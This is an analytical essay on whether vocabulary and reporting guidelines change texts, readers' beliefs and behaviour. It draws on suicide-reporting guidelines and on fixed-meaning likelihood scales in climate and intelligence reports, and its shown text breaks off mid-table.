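# Can controlled vocabulary guidelines improve how AI capabilities and risks are communicated?

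## What a vocabulary guideline is and how to tell whether it works

A vocabulary guideline is a published rule about which words or facts writers should use, avoid or define when they describe a subject. News agencies, health bodies and scientific panels have issued such rules for decades on subjects such as suicide, disease, drug side effects and climate risk, usually out of concern that the ordinary wording misled or harmed people. Rules for artificial intelligence are newer. The Associated Press, an American news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, discourages language that gives AI systems human traits, and researchers have proposed further rules for describing what these systems can do and how they fail.

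The rules come in four kinds:

- A replacement rule swaps one word for another. Many newsrooms now write "died by suicide" where they used to write "committed suicide".
- A fixed-meaning scale is a list of words, each with a stated numerical range. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, writes "likely", it means a probability of 66–100%.
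- A reserved word is one that writers may use only when a case meets set criteria. The World Health Organization long kept "airborne" for diseases that spread through very small particles over a distance.
- A content rule concerns facts rather than words. A guideline may have journalists add a helpline number to any story about a suicide.

One document often mixes several kinds of guideline, but each affects a text differently. Replacing a word can change a sentence's tone or who seems to be to blame, but it leaves the facts unchanged, and readers learn little about the subject from the change. A term from a fixed-meaning scale gives readers more information than the loose word it replaces, but only if they know the numbers it stands for. Similarly, a reserved word is more informative only to readers who know its criteria. A content rule directly adds or removes information.

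### Four steps from rule to result

For any of these rules to do good, writers first have to adopt it, then the texts they publish have to change, and then readers have to change their beliefs. If the rule is also meant to change what people do, their behaviour has to change too. A guideline can succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next.

A journal can adopt a guideline without its authors following it. The ARRIVE guidelines are a long content rule that lists facts a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how many animals there were and how they were housed. Many journals endorsed them after their publication in 2010. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger push with the journal PLOS ONE. They randomly split 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group had to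 complete a checklist, sent by email, giving the page on which their paper reported each item. The other group went through the journal's usual process. Trained reviewers, who did not know which group each paper came from, then scored the accepted papers. No paper in either group met the whole guideline. That is a harsh test, but only one of the 38 sub-items improved. Details of animal husbandry were reported in 74.1% of papers in the checklist group, compared with 52.1% in the other.

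Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and submissions still went to review if their authors ignored the request twice. This lack of enforcement probably explains much of the result. Hair and colleagues cite earlier findings that a different checklist, compulsory at ten Nature journals, improved reporting relative to comparable journals. So adherence, the share of published texts that follow a guideline, seems to depend heavily on whether anyone checks.

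A guideline may change texts without doing much to change readers' beliefs. Readers skim, or do not know that the guideline gives "likely" a numerical meaning. Even messages written to shift a belief may shift it only a little. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a meta-analysis of messages about vaccination and disease, found that the messages raised people's sense of risk by about a sixth of a standard deviation (d = 0.161). It found no significant effect on their intention to get vaccinated (d = 0.138, 95% interval from −0.071 to 0.346). The two estimates are close, so these results do not show that the messages changed beliefs but left intentions unchanged, only that a rise in perceived risk does not prove a rise in intention.

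The last gap, from belief to behaviour, is the best studied. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, reviewed meta-analyses from health, environmental and other fields and ranked interventions by how much they changed what people did. Interventions aimed at knowledge ranked last, with effects the review calls negligible. Educational approaches to climate change mitigation, for instance, had an effect of d = 0.09. Interventions that made the desired behaviour easier did far better. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of why people do or do not rely on machines, gives an explanation that applies well beyond machines. Beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions become actions only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic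 system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

These averages mostly describe campaigns meant to teach people something. A wording rule costs much less than a campaign and may reach millions of readers, so even a very small effect could be worth having. But past results suggest that a new word is unlikely to change conduct on its own.

The later steps are also measured least. Volk (2024), in *Assessing the Outputs, Outcomes, and Impacts of Science Communication*, reviewed the files of 128 science communication projects funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation. Almost all the grant holders described their projects as successful, but none had run an experiment, only 8.6% had measured their audience both before and after, and 42.2% reported no effect on participants, good or bad. They tended to report activities and media coverage instead. Evaluations of wording rules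 are prone to the same problem, because anyone with a news archive can count words, while finding out what readers believed takes a survey.

### What two kinds of study can establish

Most of the evidence on guidelines comes from before-and-after studies and randomised experiments, and they answer different questions.

A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after a change, with no randomly assigned control group. It suits guidelines because they usually take effect on a known date and for everybody at once. It can measure how far wording changed in real publications, and it can follow outcomes over years, including outcomes that can't be studied in a laboratory, such as deaths. But it provides only weak evidence about what caused a change. *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, an editorial in the Emergency Medicine Journal, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs in cardiac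 arrest. Before-and-after data suggested that the drugs saved lives, but a later randomised trial found that they did not, and that they caused more bleeding inside the skull.

Something similar can happen with wording. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, a study of papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia, compared journals that supported the ARRIVE guidelines with journals that did not. Reporting improved slightly in both after the guidelines came out. Someone who looked only at the supporting journals could easily have credited the guidelines with the improvement.

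That study depended on its comparison journals, but there are other ways to strengthen a before-and-after design. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of methods for cases where a trial is impossible or unethical. Researchers can take many measurements before and after the change, which helps reveal any trend that was already under way. They can also follow a similar population that the change did not affect, as when researchers compared alcohol-related deaths in Scotland, which introduced a minimum alcohol price in 2018, with those in England, which had no such policy. A before-and-after finding with neither safeguard deserves considerable caution.

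In a randomised experiment, chance decides which people or texts get which treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether small changes to AI advice help people use it sensibly. They had 400 online workers answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and guess the number of beans in two jars, see advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answer again. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw it with one of three aids, the simplest being a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". The experiment showed good and bad advice equally often, so the results reflect how people used the advice and not how accurate the model was.

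Experiments like this one give good evidence about how a text changes readers' beliefs, but they often don't test the other steps. A typical participant spent under ten minutes on this one, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may stop working once people have seen it many times. An experiment on readers also can't show whether any newsroom would adopt the wording.

### Calibration

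A guideline that changes what readers believe is an improvement only if it brings their beliefs closer to the facts. Calibration is the match between how probable or capable people think something is and how probable or capable it really is. Overestimating and underestimating are both miscalibration, and both do damage. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automatic navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

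Making people more cautious is not enough, as an invented example shows. Model A answers 95% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, but readers have heard both described in the same vague terms and guess 80% for each.

| What the wording does | Guess for A (truth 95%) | Guess for B (truth 60%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 80% | 80% | 17.5 points |
| Tones down both descriptions | 70% | 70% | 17.5 points |
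| Lets readers tell the models apart | 90% | 65% | 5 points |

Readers initially rate the stronger model, A, 15 points too low and the weaker model, B, 20 points too high. With toned-down wording, they rate A 25 points too low and B 10 points too high. The average error is 17.5 points in both cases. Any single guess between 60% and 95%, applied to both models, gives the same average, because the two errors always add up to 35 points. Readers can do better only if they have some way to tell A from B, and toning down the language does not give them one.

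Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Language model researchers usually call it discrimination, and they often use "calibration" more narrowly, for getting the average right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes this distinction between knowing the overall error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. A reader who guessed 77.5% for both models would have the average right but be off by 17.5 points on each. Someone choosing between the models has to judge each one separately, and by that standard the reader is badly miscalibrated.

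Real interventions sometimes produce the pattern in the second row of the table. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people played an online game meant to train them against misinformation. Afterwards they spotted more fake news (d = 0.33), but they were also more distrustful (d = 0.34) and not significantly better at telling true news from false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a related pattern in three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, and found that the interventions reduced false beliefs but increased doubt about information in general.

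The pattern does not always hold. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that the extra scepticism is an artefact of studies that show people too many false items. It also cites a meta-analysis in which training people in advance improved their ability to tell true from false.

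The results of the experiment by Bo and colleagues fell between the two. On the logic questions, the plain disclaimer helped people reject more of the bad advice and follow more of the good. On the bean jars, none of the three aids improved people's judgement about when to follow the advice. The other two aids, one highlighting the model's less certain words and one leaving out its final answer, tended to make people follow the advice less whether it was right or wrong.

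Wording can do better when it reflects a real distinction. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people saw explanations whose type depended on the language model's confidence in its answer. For all three models studied, these explanations brought readers' confidence closer to the model's true accuracy than standard explanations did, and made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a text can convey only the distinctions its writer can make. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that models' confidence signals score 0.70–0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

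### Missed warnings and false alarms

A guideline can also make readers' beliefs more accurate on average while making an important one less accurate. If a rule tempers 99 exaggerated claims and one accurate description of a serious danger, readers' beliefs become more accurate overall, but the people exposed to that danger are worse off.

A missed warning occurs when writers don't describe a real danger as one, and a false alarm occurs when they warn of a danger that isn't real. Unless writers know more about the danger, it is hard to reduce one without increasing the other. This is clearest with reserved words. If a health body requires stronger proof before using an alarming term, it will raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real dangers or name them later. False alarms frighten people needlessly, and repeated ones can lead people to ignore warnings, including those about real dangers,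 an effect known as alarm fatigue.

Missed warnings are much harder to count. A researcher can collect alarming articles and check which of the dangers turned out to be real. But when nobody described a danger, there is no article to collect, and the omission may be discovered only after someone has been hurt. A newsroom that banned the word "dangerous" would score perfectly on any count of the word's misuse, even if it failed to warn readers of real dangers. For dangers that have not happened yet, nobody knows the true probability, so researchers can't check whether a reader's belief is accurate. Sometimes they can establish only whether readers understood the probability the writer had in mind.

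We can therefore judge any guideline, whether it concerns suicide, climate or AI, by asking whether it brought readers' beliefs closer to the facts and whether any real warning was lost.

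## Suicide reporting guidelines and what they changed

Guidelines on reporting suicide make a good first case because researchers have studied how some of them affected both news coverage and suicide deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first guidelines for journalists in 2000 and has revised them three times since. Many countries have their own versions. The guidelines are mainly meant to prevent deaths, and researchers evaluating them mostly count articles and deaths and rarely ask what readers came to believe.

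### How coverage can affect suicides

Since the 1970s, researchers have repeatedly found that suicides rise after the press heavily covers one. They call this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose death some readers reportedly imitated. The usual explanation is social learning, in which someone already in crisis identifies with the person in the story and comes to see suicide as a way out.

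Celebrity suicides seem to have the largest effect on later suicides. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three Korean celebrities* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by 13% after coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by the same method rose by 30% when the coverage named the method. Kim and colleagues also counted weekly suicides in South Korea after three popular singers died by suicide between 2017 and 2019, allowing for season, weather and the state of the economy. In the worst weeks the rate was 21% to 30% above normal, and the rise was concentrated among women and people under 30.

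Suicides could rise after a famous death for reasons other than news coverage, so it helps to know whether they rise more where more people see the coverage. In *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck compared suicides in the three weeks before and after heavy coverage of an Austrian celebrity's suicide. The country's largest newspaper reached almost half the population, but its readership varied widely by region. Suicides rose more where more people read it, and differences in readership explained 40% of the variation between regions.

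Coverage may also protect people. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues analysed 497 media items in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010) and coined the term "Papageno effect" for a fall in suicides after stories about people who came through a crisis. The term refers to Papageno in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is preparing to take his own life when others persuade him not to.

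Experiments give less support to the Werther effect. In *Dangerous Words*, Anestis, Bryan and May (2015) had people read a suicide story that broke the guidelines, the same story without the violations, or a story about a death from cancer, then followed them for a month. They concluded that some of the guidelines may be unnecessary. Among at-risk participants, some violations were associated with a lower likelihood of a later attempt. In *Effects of exposure to multiple, graphic suicide news articles*, Williams, Gauthier and Witte randomly assigned 420 people to read suicide stories or neutral ones and found no significant differences overall.

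These results are evidence against the idea that a graphic article harms the ordinary reader. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare for an experiment of this size to measure. The average suicide rate in the wealthy countries of the OECD is about 11 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 420 people would average less than one suicide every 20 years. A newspaper with millions of readers could contribute to several deaths a month without an experiment like this detecting it.

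### What the guidelines ask

The 2023 edition of WHO's *Preventing suicide*, produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, makes 14 recommendations, eight of them about content. Journalists should say where to find help. In the United States and Canada, for example, anyone in crisis can call or text 988, and in the United Kingdom and Ireland they can call the Samaritans on 116 123. Journalists should also give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and tell stories of people who coped. They should leave out the method, the location, the contents of any note, and photographs or links, and should not attribute a death to a single cause.

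Three more recommendations call for care with celebrity deaths, bereaved interviewees and the journalists' own wellbeing. One advises against making suicide the top story or covering it repeatedly. The remaining two are about language, and advise in general terms against sensational wording, one in the story and the other in the headline. Advice on particular phrases, such as avoiding "committed suicide", appears in the explanatory text of some editions.

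These guidelines mostly change which facts reach the reader, and rules that replace one word with another can do this too. The South Korean guidelines tell journalists to write "death" instead of "suicide" in headlines, which may protect vulnerable readers. But people who read only the headline no longer learn that the death was a suicide, and may underestimate how common suicide is.

### Vienna and Austria

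The best-known success comes from Vienna, where subway suicides rose steeply from 1984 until mid-1987. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote media guidelines and took them to the newspapers. Suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years, according to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994). *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) reports a fall of more than 80% in suicides and attempts combined. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) cites 19 deaths in the first half of 1987 and 3 in the second.

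If deaths had been fluctuating around a steady level, a split as uneven as 19 to 3 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the association stepped in after a three-year climb, and a count at its peak is more likely to fall than to rise further, whatever anyone does (regression towards the mean). A cluster of imitative deaths may also end on its own. The numbers had been lower before 1984, so the low years after 1987 may partly have been a return to normal. The timing is evidence that the campaign helped, since deaths fell abruptly within months of the guidelines.

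The Vienna study had no control group, such as an underground railway in another city where newspapers didn't change their reporting. Nobody systematically analysed the coverage either, as Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* (2023), so the evidence that it improved is the researchers' own impression. The newspapers had also agreed to stop reporting individual cases, so even if the campaign caused the whole fall, the study shows the effect of not reporting them. It doesn't establish whether more careful articles would have had the same effect.

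A 2007 study, which Belur and colleagues also summarise, covered the whole of Austria and had a stronger design, an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in a long-running trend. Using annual figures from 1946 onwards, about 40 years before the guidelines and 18 after, the researchers estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year than the earlier pattern predicted (95% interval 13 to 149). They also split the country into three areas by readership of the cooperating newspapers, and the fall came mainly from the area with the highest readership.

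That regional difference is the best evidence in the Austrian case, because it works a little like a control group. A time series can account for a decline that was already under way, but it can't rule out another cause that began at about the same time, such as better treatment for depression. To explain the regional difference, that other cause would have had to have more effect in the areas where the cooperating papers sold well. This is possible, since those areas may have differed in other ways too, but it is a less likely coincidence.

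### Fifteen studies together

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting before and after a guideline came out, and three measured suicides. The researchers matched each study's criteria to the WHO recommendations and left out the one on journalists' wellbeing, which no study had assessed. The table gives their results for the other 13.

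| Recommendation | Kind of rule | Studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | Content | 13 | 1.56 (1.30–1.88) |
| Leave out the method | Content | 12 | 1.33 (1.15–1.53) |
| Do not reduce a suicide to one cause | Content | 10 | 1.16 (1.02–1.33) |
| Say where to find help | Content | 8 | 3.48 (0.92–13.10) |
| Tell stories of coping | Content | 7 | 2.04 (0.83–5.03) |
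| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | Care | 5 | 1.79 (0.82–3.91) |
| Leave out the location | Content | 7 | 1.12 (0.90–1.38) |
| Avoid sensational or romantic treatment | Wording | 11 | 1.12 (0.98–1.29) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Wording | 12 | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |
| Take care when interviewing the bereaved | Care | 5 | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| Leave out photographs, video and links | Content | 11 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |
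| Do not make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | Placement | 6 | 0.98 (0.78–1.12) |
| Leave out details of a suicide note | Content | 6 | 0.96 (0.93–1.00) |

The risk ratio is the share of articles that followed a recommendation after the guideline came out, divided by the share that followed it before. If 30 articles in 100 left out the method before and 40 did so afterwards, the ratio is 1.33. A ratio of 1 means no change. Only the first three rows show clear gains, and all three are content rules. Neither wording rule shows a clear change.

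A ratio close to 1 can understate a large improvement, though, when most articles already followed the rule. In a Canadian study in the meta-analysis, the share of articles with a photograph of the person who had died fell from 17.1% to 0.5%, yet the ratio is only 1.20 because 82.9% of articles had no such photograph to begin with. The ratios for the wording rules may understate improvement for the same reason, since outright sensationalism probably appeared in only a minority of articles in many of these newspapers.

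When few articles followed a rule at the start, the ratio can be large but uncertain. The ratio for telling readers where to find help is the highest in the table, at 3.48, but its interval runs from a slight decline to a thirteenfold increase because results varied greatly between countries.

The third gain, on single causes, is the least certain. Its interval only just excludes 1, and smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Judging whether an article oversimplifies a death is also partly subjective, and none of the 15 studies used an existing standard scoring system. The 14 studies of reporting quality were all before-and-after comparisons, so some of the improvement might have happened without guidelines, as it did at journals that never endorsed ARRIVE.

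In the German study *News for life*, researchers invited 63 newsrooms in 2019 to watch a short training video on responsible reporting, and 22 took part. They then coded 4,015 articles from all 63. Stories that named a method or location fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But they fell across the press, and the participating newsrooms did no better than the 41 that had not taken part. Without that comparison, the training would have looked like a clear success. Good practice may have spread between newsrooms, or something else may have changed in the news that year.

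Arendt and colleagues did report one difference. Days with an unusually large number of harmful stories seemed to become rarer in the participating newsrooms, which accounted for 4 of 13 such spikes before the training and 4 of 19 afterwards. They reported this as significant (p = 0.019), but that figure comes from comparing the 15 later spikes in non-participating newsrooms with the 4 in participating ones, and there were nearly twice as many non-participating newsrooms. Comparing 4 in 13 with 4 in 19 directly gives p = 0.68, so chance could easily explain the change. The researchers also tentatively estimated 17 fewer suicides over a year in the states with participating newsrooms, but it is hard to credit the training with this when the coverage barely differed.

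Scotti Requena and colleagues compared yearly suicide rates before and after the guidelines and found a pooled rate ratio of 0.97, which taken at face value is a 3% fall. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.11, so the data fit anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The estimate combines only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, with very different results.

This is not evidence that guidelines have no effect on deaths. Greater Toronto recorded about 70 suicides a month in the years before its press improved its reporting. A 3% fall would mean about 25 fewer deaths a year, which would easily justify a set of guidelines and a few workshops. But monthly numbers vary so much that it would take many years of data to detect a fall of that size.

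In South Korea, suicides rose even when almost all coverage followed a central rule, which is to leave out the method. After the deaths of the second and third singers in 2019, 99.6% of media reports omitted it, compared with 33.3% in a study from 2005. Yet suicides rose roughly 30% in the worst week, compared with 21% after the first singer's death, which came before the guidelines were tightened in 2018. The comparison is rough, because the two deaths in 2019 were only six weeks apart and their worst weeks were practically the same week in December. Kim and colleagues point out that an earlier study found a much larger rise after an actress's death, 73% in the first week. Leaving out the method may have helped, but the deaths still received a great deal of attention.

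### Involving journalists

Scotti Requena and colleagues planned to test whether guidelines work better when they are actively promoted, but couldn't because the original studies did not report promotion consistently. Six of the 15 mention no training or outreach, though some may have taken place without being recorded. Their explanation for the differences between countries is therefore an untested judgement. Several of them carried out the original studies, so they are well informed but not neutral.

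Austria and Australia are cited as the countries where cooperation between guideline developers and the press worked. In Austria, the fall in suicides was clearest in regions where the two worked closely together. Journalists had input from the start on the Australian guidelines, which date from 2002. Project staff went to newsrooms for briefings and drop-in visits and answered questions as they came up. Australian reporting improved even on celebrity suicides, where most other countries made little clear progress. All Australian journalism schools now teach the guidelines.

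Canada started with two competing sets of guidelines, one issued by the Canadian Psychiatric Association in 2009 and the other, *Mindset*, published by a group of journalists in 2014. Much of the advice overlapped, but the journalists disputed that coverage leads to imitation. They told reporters not to "shy away from writing about suicide" and to cover suicides as they would murders. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in harmful content in the months after *Mindset* came out, and more articles that described a method in detail.

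From late 2015, suicide researchers held forums and symposia with editors and reporters. One of *Mindset*'s main authors helped write the psychiatrists' new guidelines, and the researchers commented on later editions of *Mindset*. Sinyor and colleagues then compared 450 articles from the six years before this effort with 218 from the three years after late 2018, when its main activities had ended. The share of articles naming a method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%. The share listing community resources rose from 1.1% to 28.0%, and the share describing warning signs rose from 0.9% to 34.9%.

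Part of this may reflect a change of subject. Articles about one person's death or crisis fell from 78.2% of the sample to 34.4%, and an article on research or public policy has less reason to mention a method. The share of articles that gave a simplistic reason for a suicide rose from 8.7% to 20.6%, even though the guidelines warn against this.

Suicides in Greater Toronto averaged 70.1 a month before the final period and 62.2 during it. The time-series model estimated the drop at 5.4 a month, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the period included the pandemic. The researchers suspect that the press was still publishing the wrong kind of story. In 2020 and 2021, 55% of 3,065 articles were mainly about a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4% were about someone who survived. An article that leaves out the method and includes a helpline number can still give readers the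 impression that a suicidal crisis usually ends in death.

### Press freedom

One of journalists' two main objections to the guidelines is about evidence. The first edition of *Mindset* said that long-term statistics did not bear out the fear of contagion. An article from the American journalism institute Poynter (2018) said that no conclusive study had linked contagion to media coverage before the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould's study of suicide clusters among young people. Researchers had been publishing studies that reported such a link since the 1970s, so they and journalists evidently disagreed about what counts as proof. The third edition of *Mindset*, from 2020, calls contagion "a clinical concern supported by robust evidence".

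The other objection is that reporters should tell the full story without outsiders deciding which facts to leave out, and that if newspapers avoid suicide, the public may not realise how many people die by it. Ayal Schaffer, a psychiatrist at the University of Toronto who worked on the Canadian studies, told Linda Carroll of Reuters Health that the researchers were not saying news organisations shouldn't report on suicide. The guidelines are mostly voluntary, although some press councils have put parts of them into their codes. Several recommendations ask for more reporting on prevention and recovery.

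Those replies answer the objection for most of the list. Readers lose very little when an article leaves out the method, and research gives a reason to leave it out. The objection has more force against rules that remove the subject, such as the agreement in Vienna to stop covering cases or the Korean rule on headlines. If several patients of one hospital die by suicide, or deaths keep happening at a place that the authorities have failed to make safe, the public needs to know, and a newspaper that has stopped reporting suicides can't tell them. The guidelines' supporters count the deaths that follow bad coverage, but none of the 15 studies counted stories like these that went unwritten.

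### "Committed suicide" and other single phrases

The best-known advice in this field is to replace the phrase "committed suicide". The 2008 edition of the WHO guidelines told journalists not to use it, because it implies a crime, adds to the stigma on bereaved families and may discourage people from seeking help. Even specialists have been slow to drop it. *Commit to change*, a 2016 article by researchers who wanted to end its use, found the phrase in one in eight articles that the three leading journals on suicide published in 2015.

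People hear a moral judgement in the phrase "committed suicide". In *Depicted Immorality Influences the Perceived Applicability of the Phrase "Committed Suicide"*, a large majority of 154 students picked it over "died by suicide" as the phrase that suggests immorality. They also found it more fitting when the researchers had described the death as immoral. These results don't show that the phrase changes people's attitudes.

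A student project, *Language and Attitudes Towards Suicide*, randomly gave 230 people one of two versions of a questionnaire on attitudes to suicide, identical except that one said "committed suicide" and the other "died by suicide". People who read "committed" gave slightly less compassionate answers, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.246, p = 0.067). The study was too small to settle the matter, since reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 260 people in each group, more than twice as many as it had.

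Arendt, Scherr and colleagues ran a larger experiment in German (*The role of language in suicide reporting*, 2018). German has three common words for suicide: the neutral *Suizid*, *Selbstmord* ("self-murder") and *Freitod* ("free death"). Guidelines advise against the last two. They randomly assigned 451 people to four groups. Three groups read the same three news reports, with a different word for suicide used 15 times in each group's version. The fourth group read reports about murders.

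When readers summarised the reports, each group used the word it had read more than the other two. Readers of *Freitod* were also somewhat more accepting of suicide by people with incurable diseases, scoring 5.44 on a seven-point scale against 4.99 for readers of *Suizid* (d = 0.33). General attitudes to suicide and support for prevention did not differ between the groups.

*Selbstmord* is the closest German equivalent of "committed suicide", since both suggest a crime. People who read it scored 4.91 on the question about incurable disease, almost the same as those who read the neutral word. So the experiment supports the advice against *Freitod*, which presents suicide as a free choice, more strongly than the advice against words that suggest a crime. But it measured attitudes after a single sitting, and the researchers had excluded people who scored high on a test of hopelessness, to protect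 them. It would not have detected stigma that builds up over years or mainly affects people in crisis.

The recommended replacement, "died by suicide", has critics as well. *Language use and suicide*, a 2019 survey of people affected by suicide, notes that it may remove a person's agency from the sentence. Respondents rated it among the most acceptable phrases, along with "took their own life" and "ended their life". They disagreed most about "commit suicide", which some found perfectly acceptable. A newsroom can reasonably drop that phrase to avoid hurting bereaved readers, even if the change never alters anyone's attitude to suicide.

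## Likelihood words with fixed numbers in climate reports, intelligence assessments and medicine leaflets

"Died by suicide" and "committed suicide" report the same fact, but in a sentence like "flooding is likely", readers learn the probability from a single word, and people disagree widely about what that word means. Several organisations have responded with scales that give words such as "likely" and "rare" fixed meanings. Psychologists have asked readers what numbers they think of when they see these words, so the evidence on understanding is much better than for suicide reporting.

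The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons shows why such words matter. The secret assessments behind it included warnings that the evidence was limited. An official inquiry later found that the public version had dropped those warnings or left them unclear, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) recount in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. A scale that assigns numbers to likelihood words addresses the narrower problem of readers taking "likely" to mean the wrong number. It would not have prevented this loss of warnings, because it binds the analysts who write an assessment and not the officials who rewrite it for the public.

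### The three scales

The table gives the likelihood scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, along with the European Commission's terms for side effects in medicine leaflets. Each column runs from most to least probable, but the side-effect terms do not correspond to the other terms in the same row.

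| Climate reports (IPCC) | US intelligence (ICD 203) | Side effects (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Very common: over 10% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Common: 1–10% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Uncommon: 0.1–1% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Rare: 0.01–0.1% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Very rare: under 0.01% |
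| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% probability counts as both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the panel means 70% or 95%. The ICD 203 ranges meet without overlapping. The two scales also define "likely" differently, so an event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, lists two more official versions of "likely", 60–90% at NATO and 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority.

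The IPCC also has a confidence scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no numbers. Authors choose a level based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, so "high confidence" describes the state of the research and is not a probability. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces how this system grew. In the first assessment report, only the physical scientists used uncertainty language. The first common guidance came with the third report, and since the fifth, all three working groups have followed the same guidance note.

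The IPCC used the defined terms more often in its fifth report than in its fourth, and more often still in the special reports that followed. But as Teigen points out, it also keeps using "can" and "could", which are not on the scale.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one experiment the average answer was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". The official scale puts those words at least 33 points apart, but these averages were 10 points apart. Only 21% of answers fell within the official ranges when people saw no numbers, 19% when they had the scale in a separate table, and 30% when the numbers appeared next to the word.

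In another of the team's experiments, 27% of answers fell within the official range when people had a link to the table, and 40% did when the sentence included the numbers. Participants followed the link only about one time in eight. In 2014 Budescu's team published the same kind of comparison for 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the languages, readers generally interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and including numbers in the sentence brought their interpretations nearer to the official meaning.

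This pull towards 50% weakens the warnings in climate reports. When IPCC authors write that heatwaves will "very likely" become more frequent, they mean a probability of at least 90%, so a reader who takes this to mean 70% gets a milder message than intended. Budescu's team also found that interpretations varied with people's politics and their beliefs about climate change.

In *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, Milne, Glendining and colleagues (2015) tested six ways of presenting uncertainty on 64 people who use such estimates in their work. The participants thought the IPCC's likelihood words were a good method of communication, but also that they gave too little information and could mislead.

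Writers don't always share the official meanings either. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which intelligence analysts' understanding of the terms did not match their organisation's scale, though another study, of a Canadian intelligence unit, found that participants' understanding matched the unit's intended meanings fairly well. Weather forecasters learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but how they translate the phrases still varies with context.

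### Where to put the number

Wintle and colleagues ran the clearest test of how to show readers the numbers attached to likelihood words. They recruited 924 volunteers, just over half of them in Australia, and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One sentence stated that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant.

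The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. Ranges that do not touch get a negative score.

| How the numbers appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
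|---|---|---|
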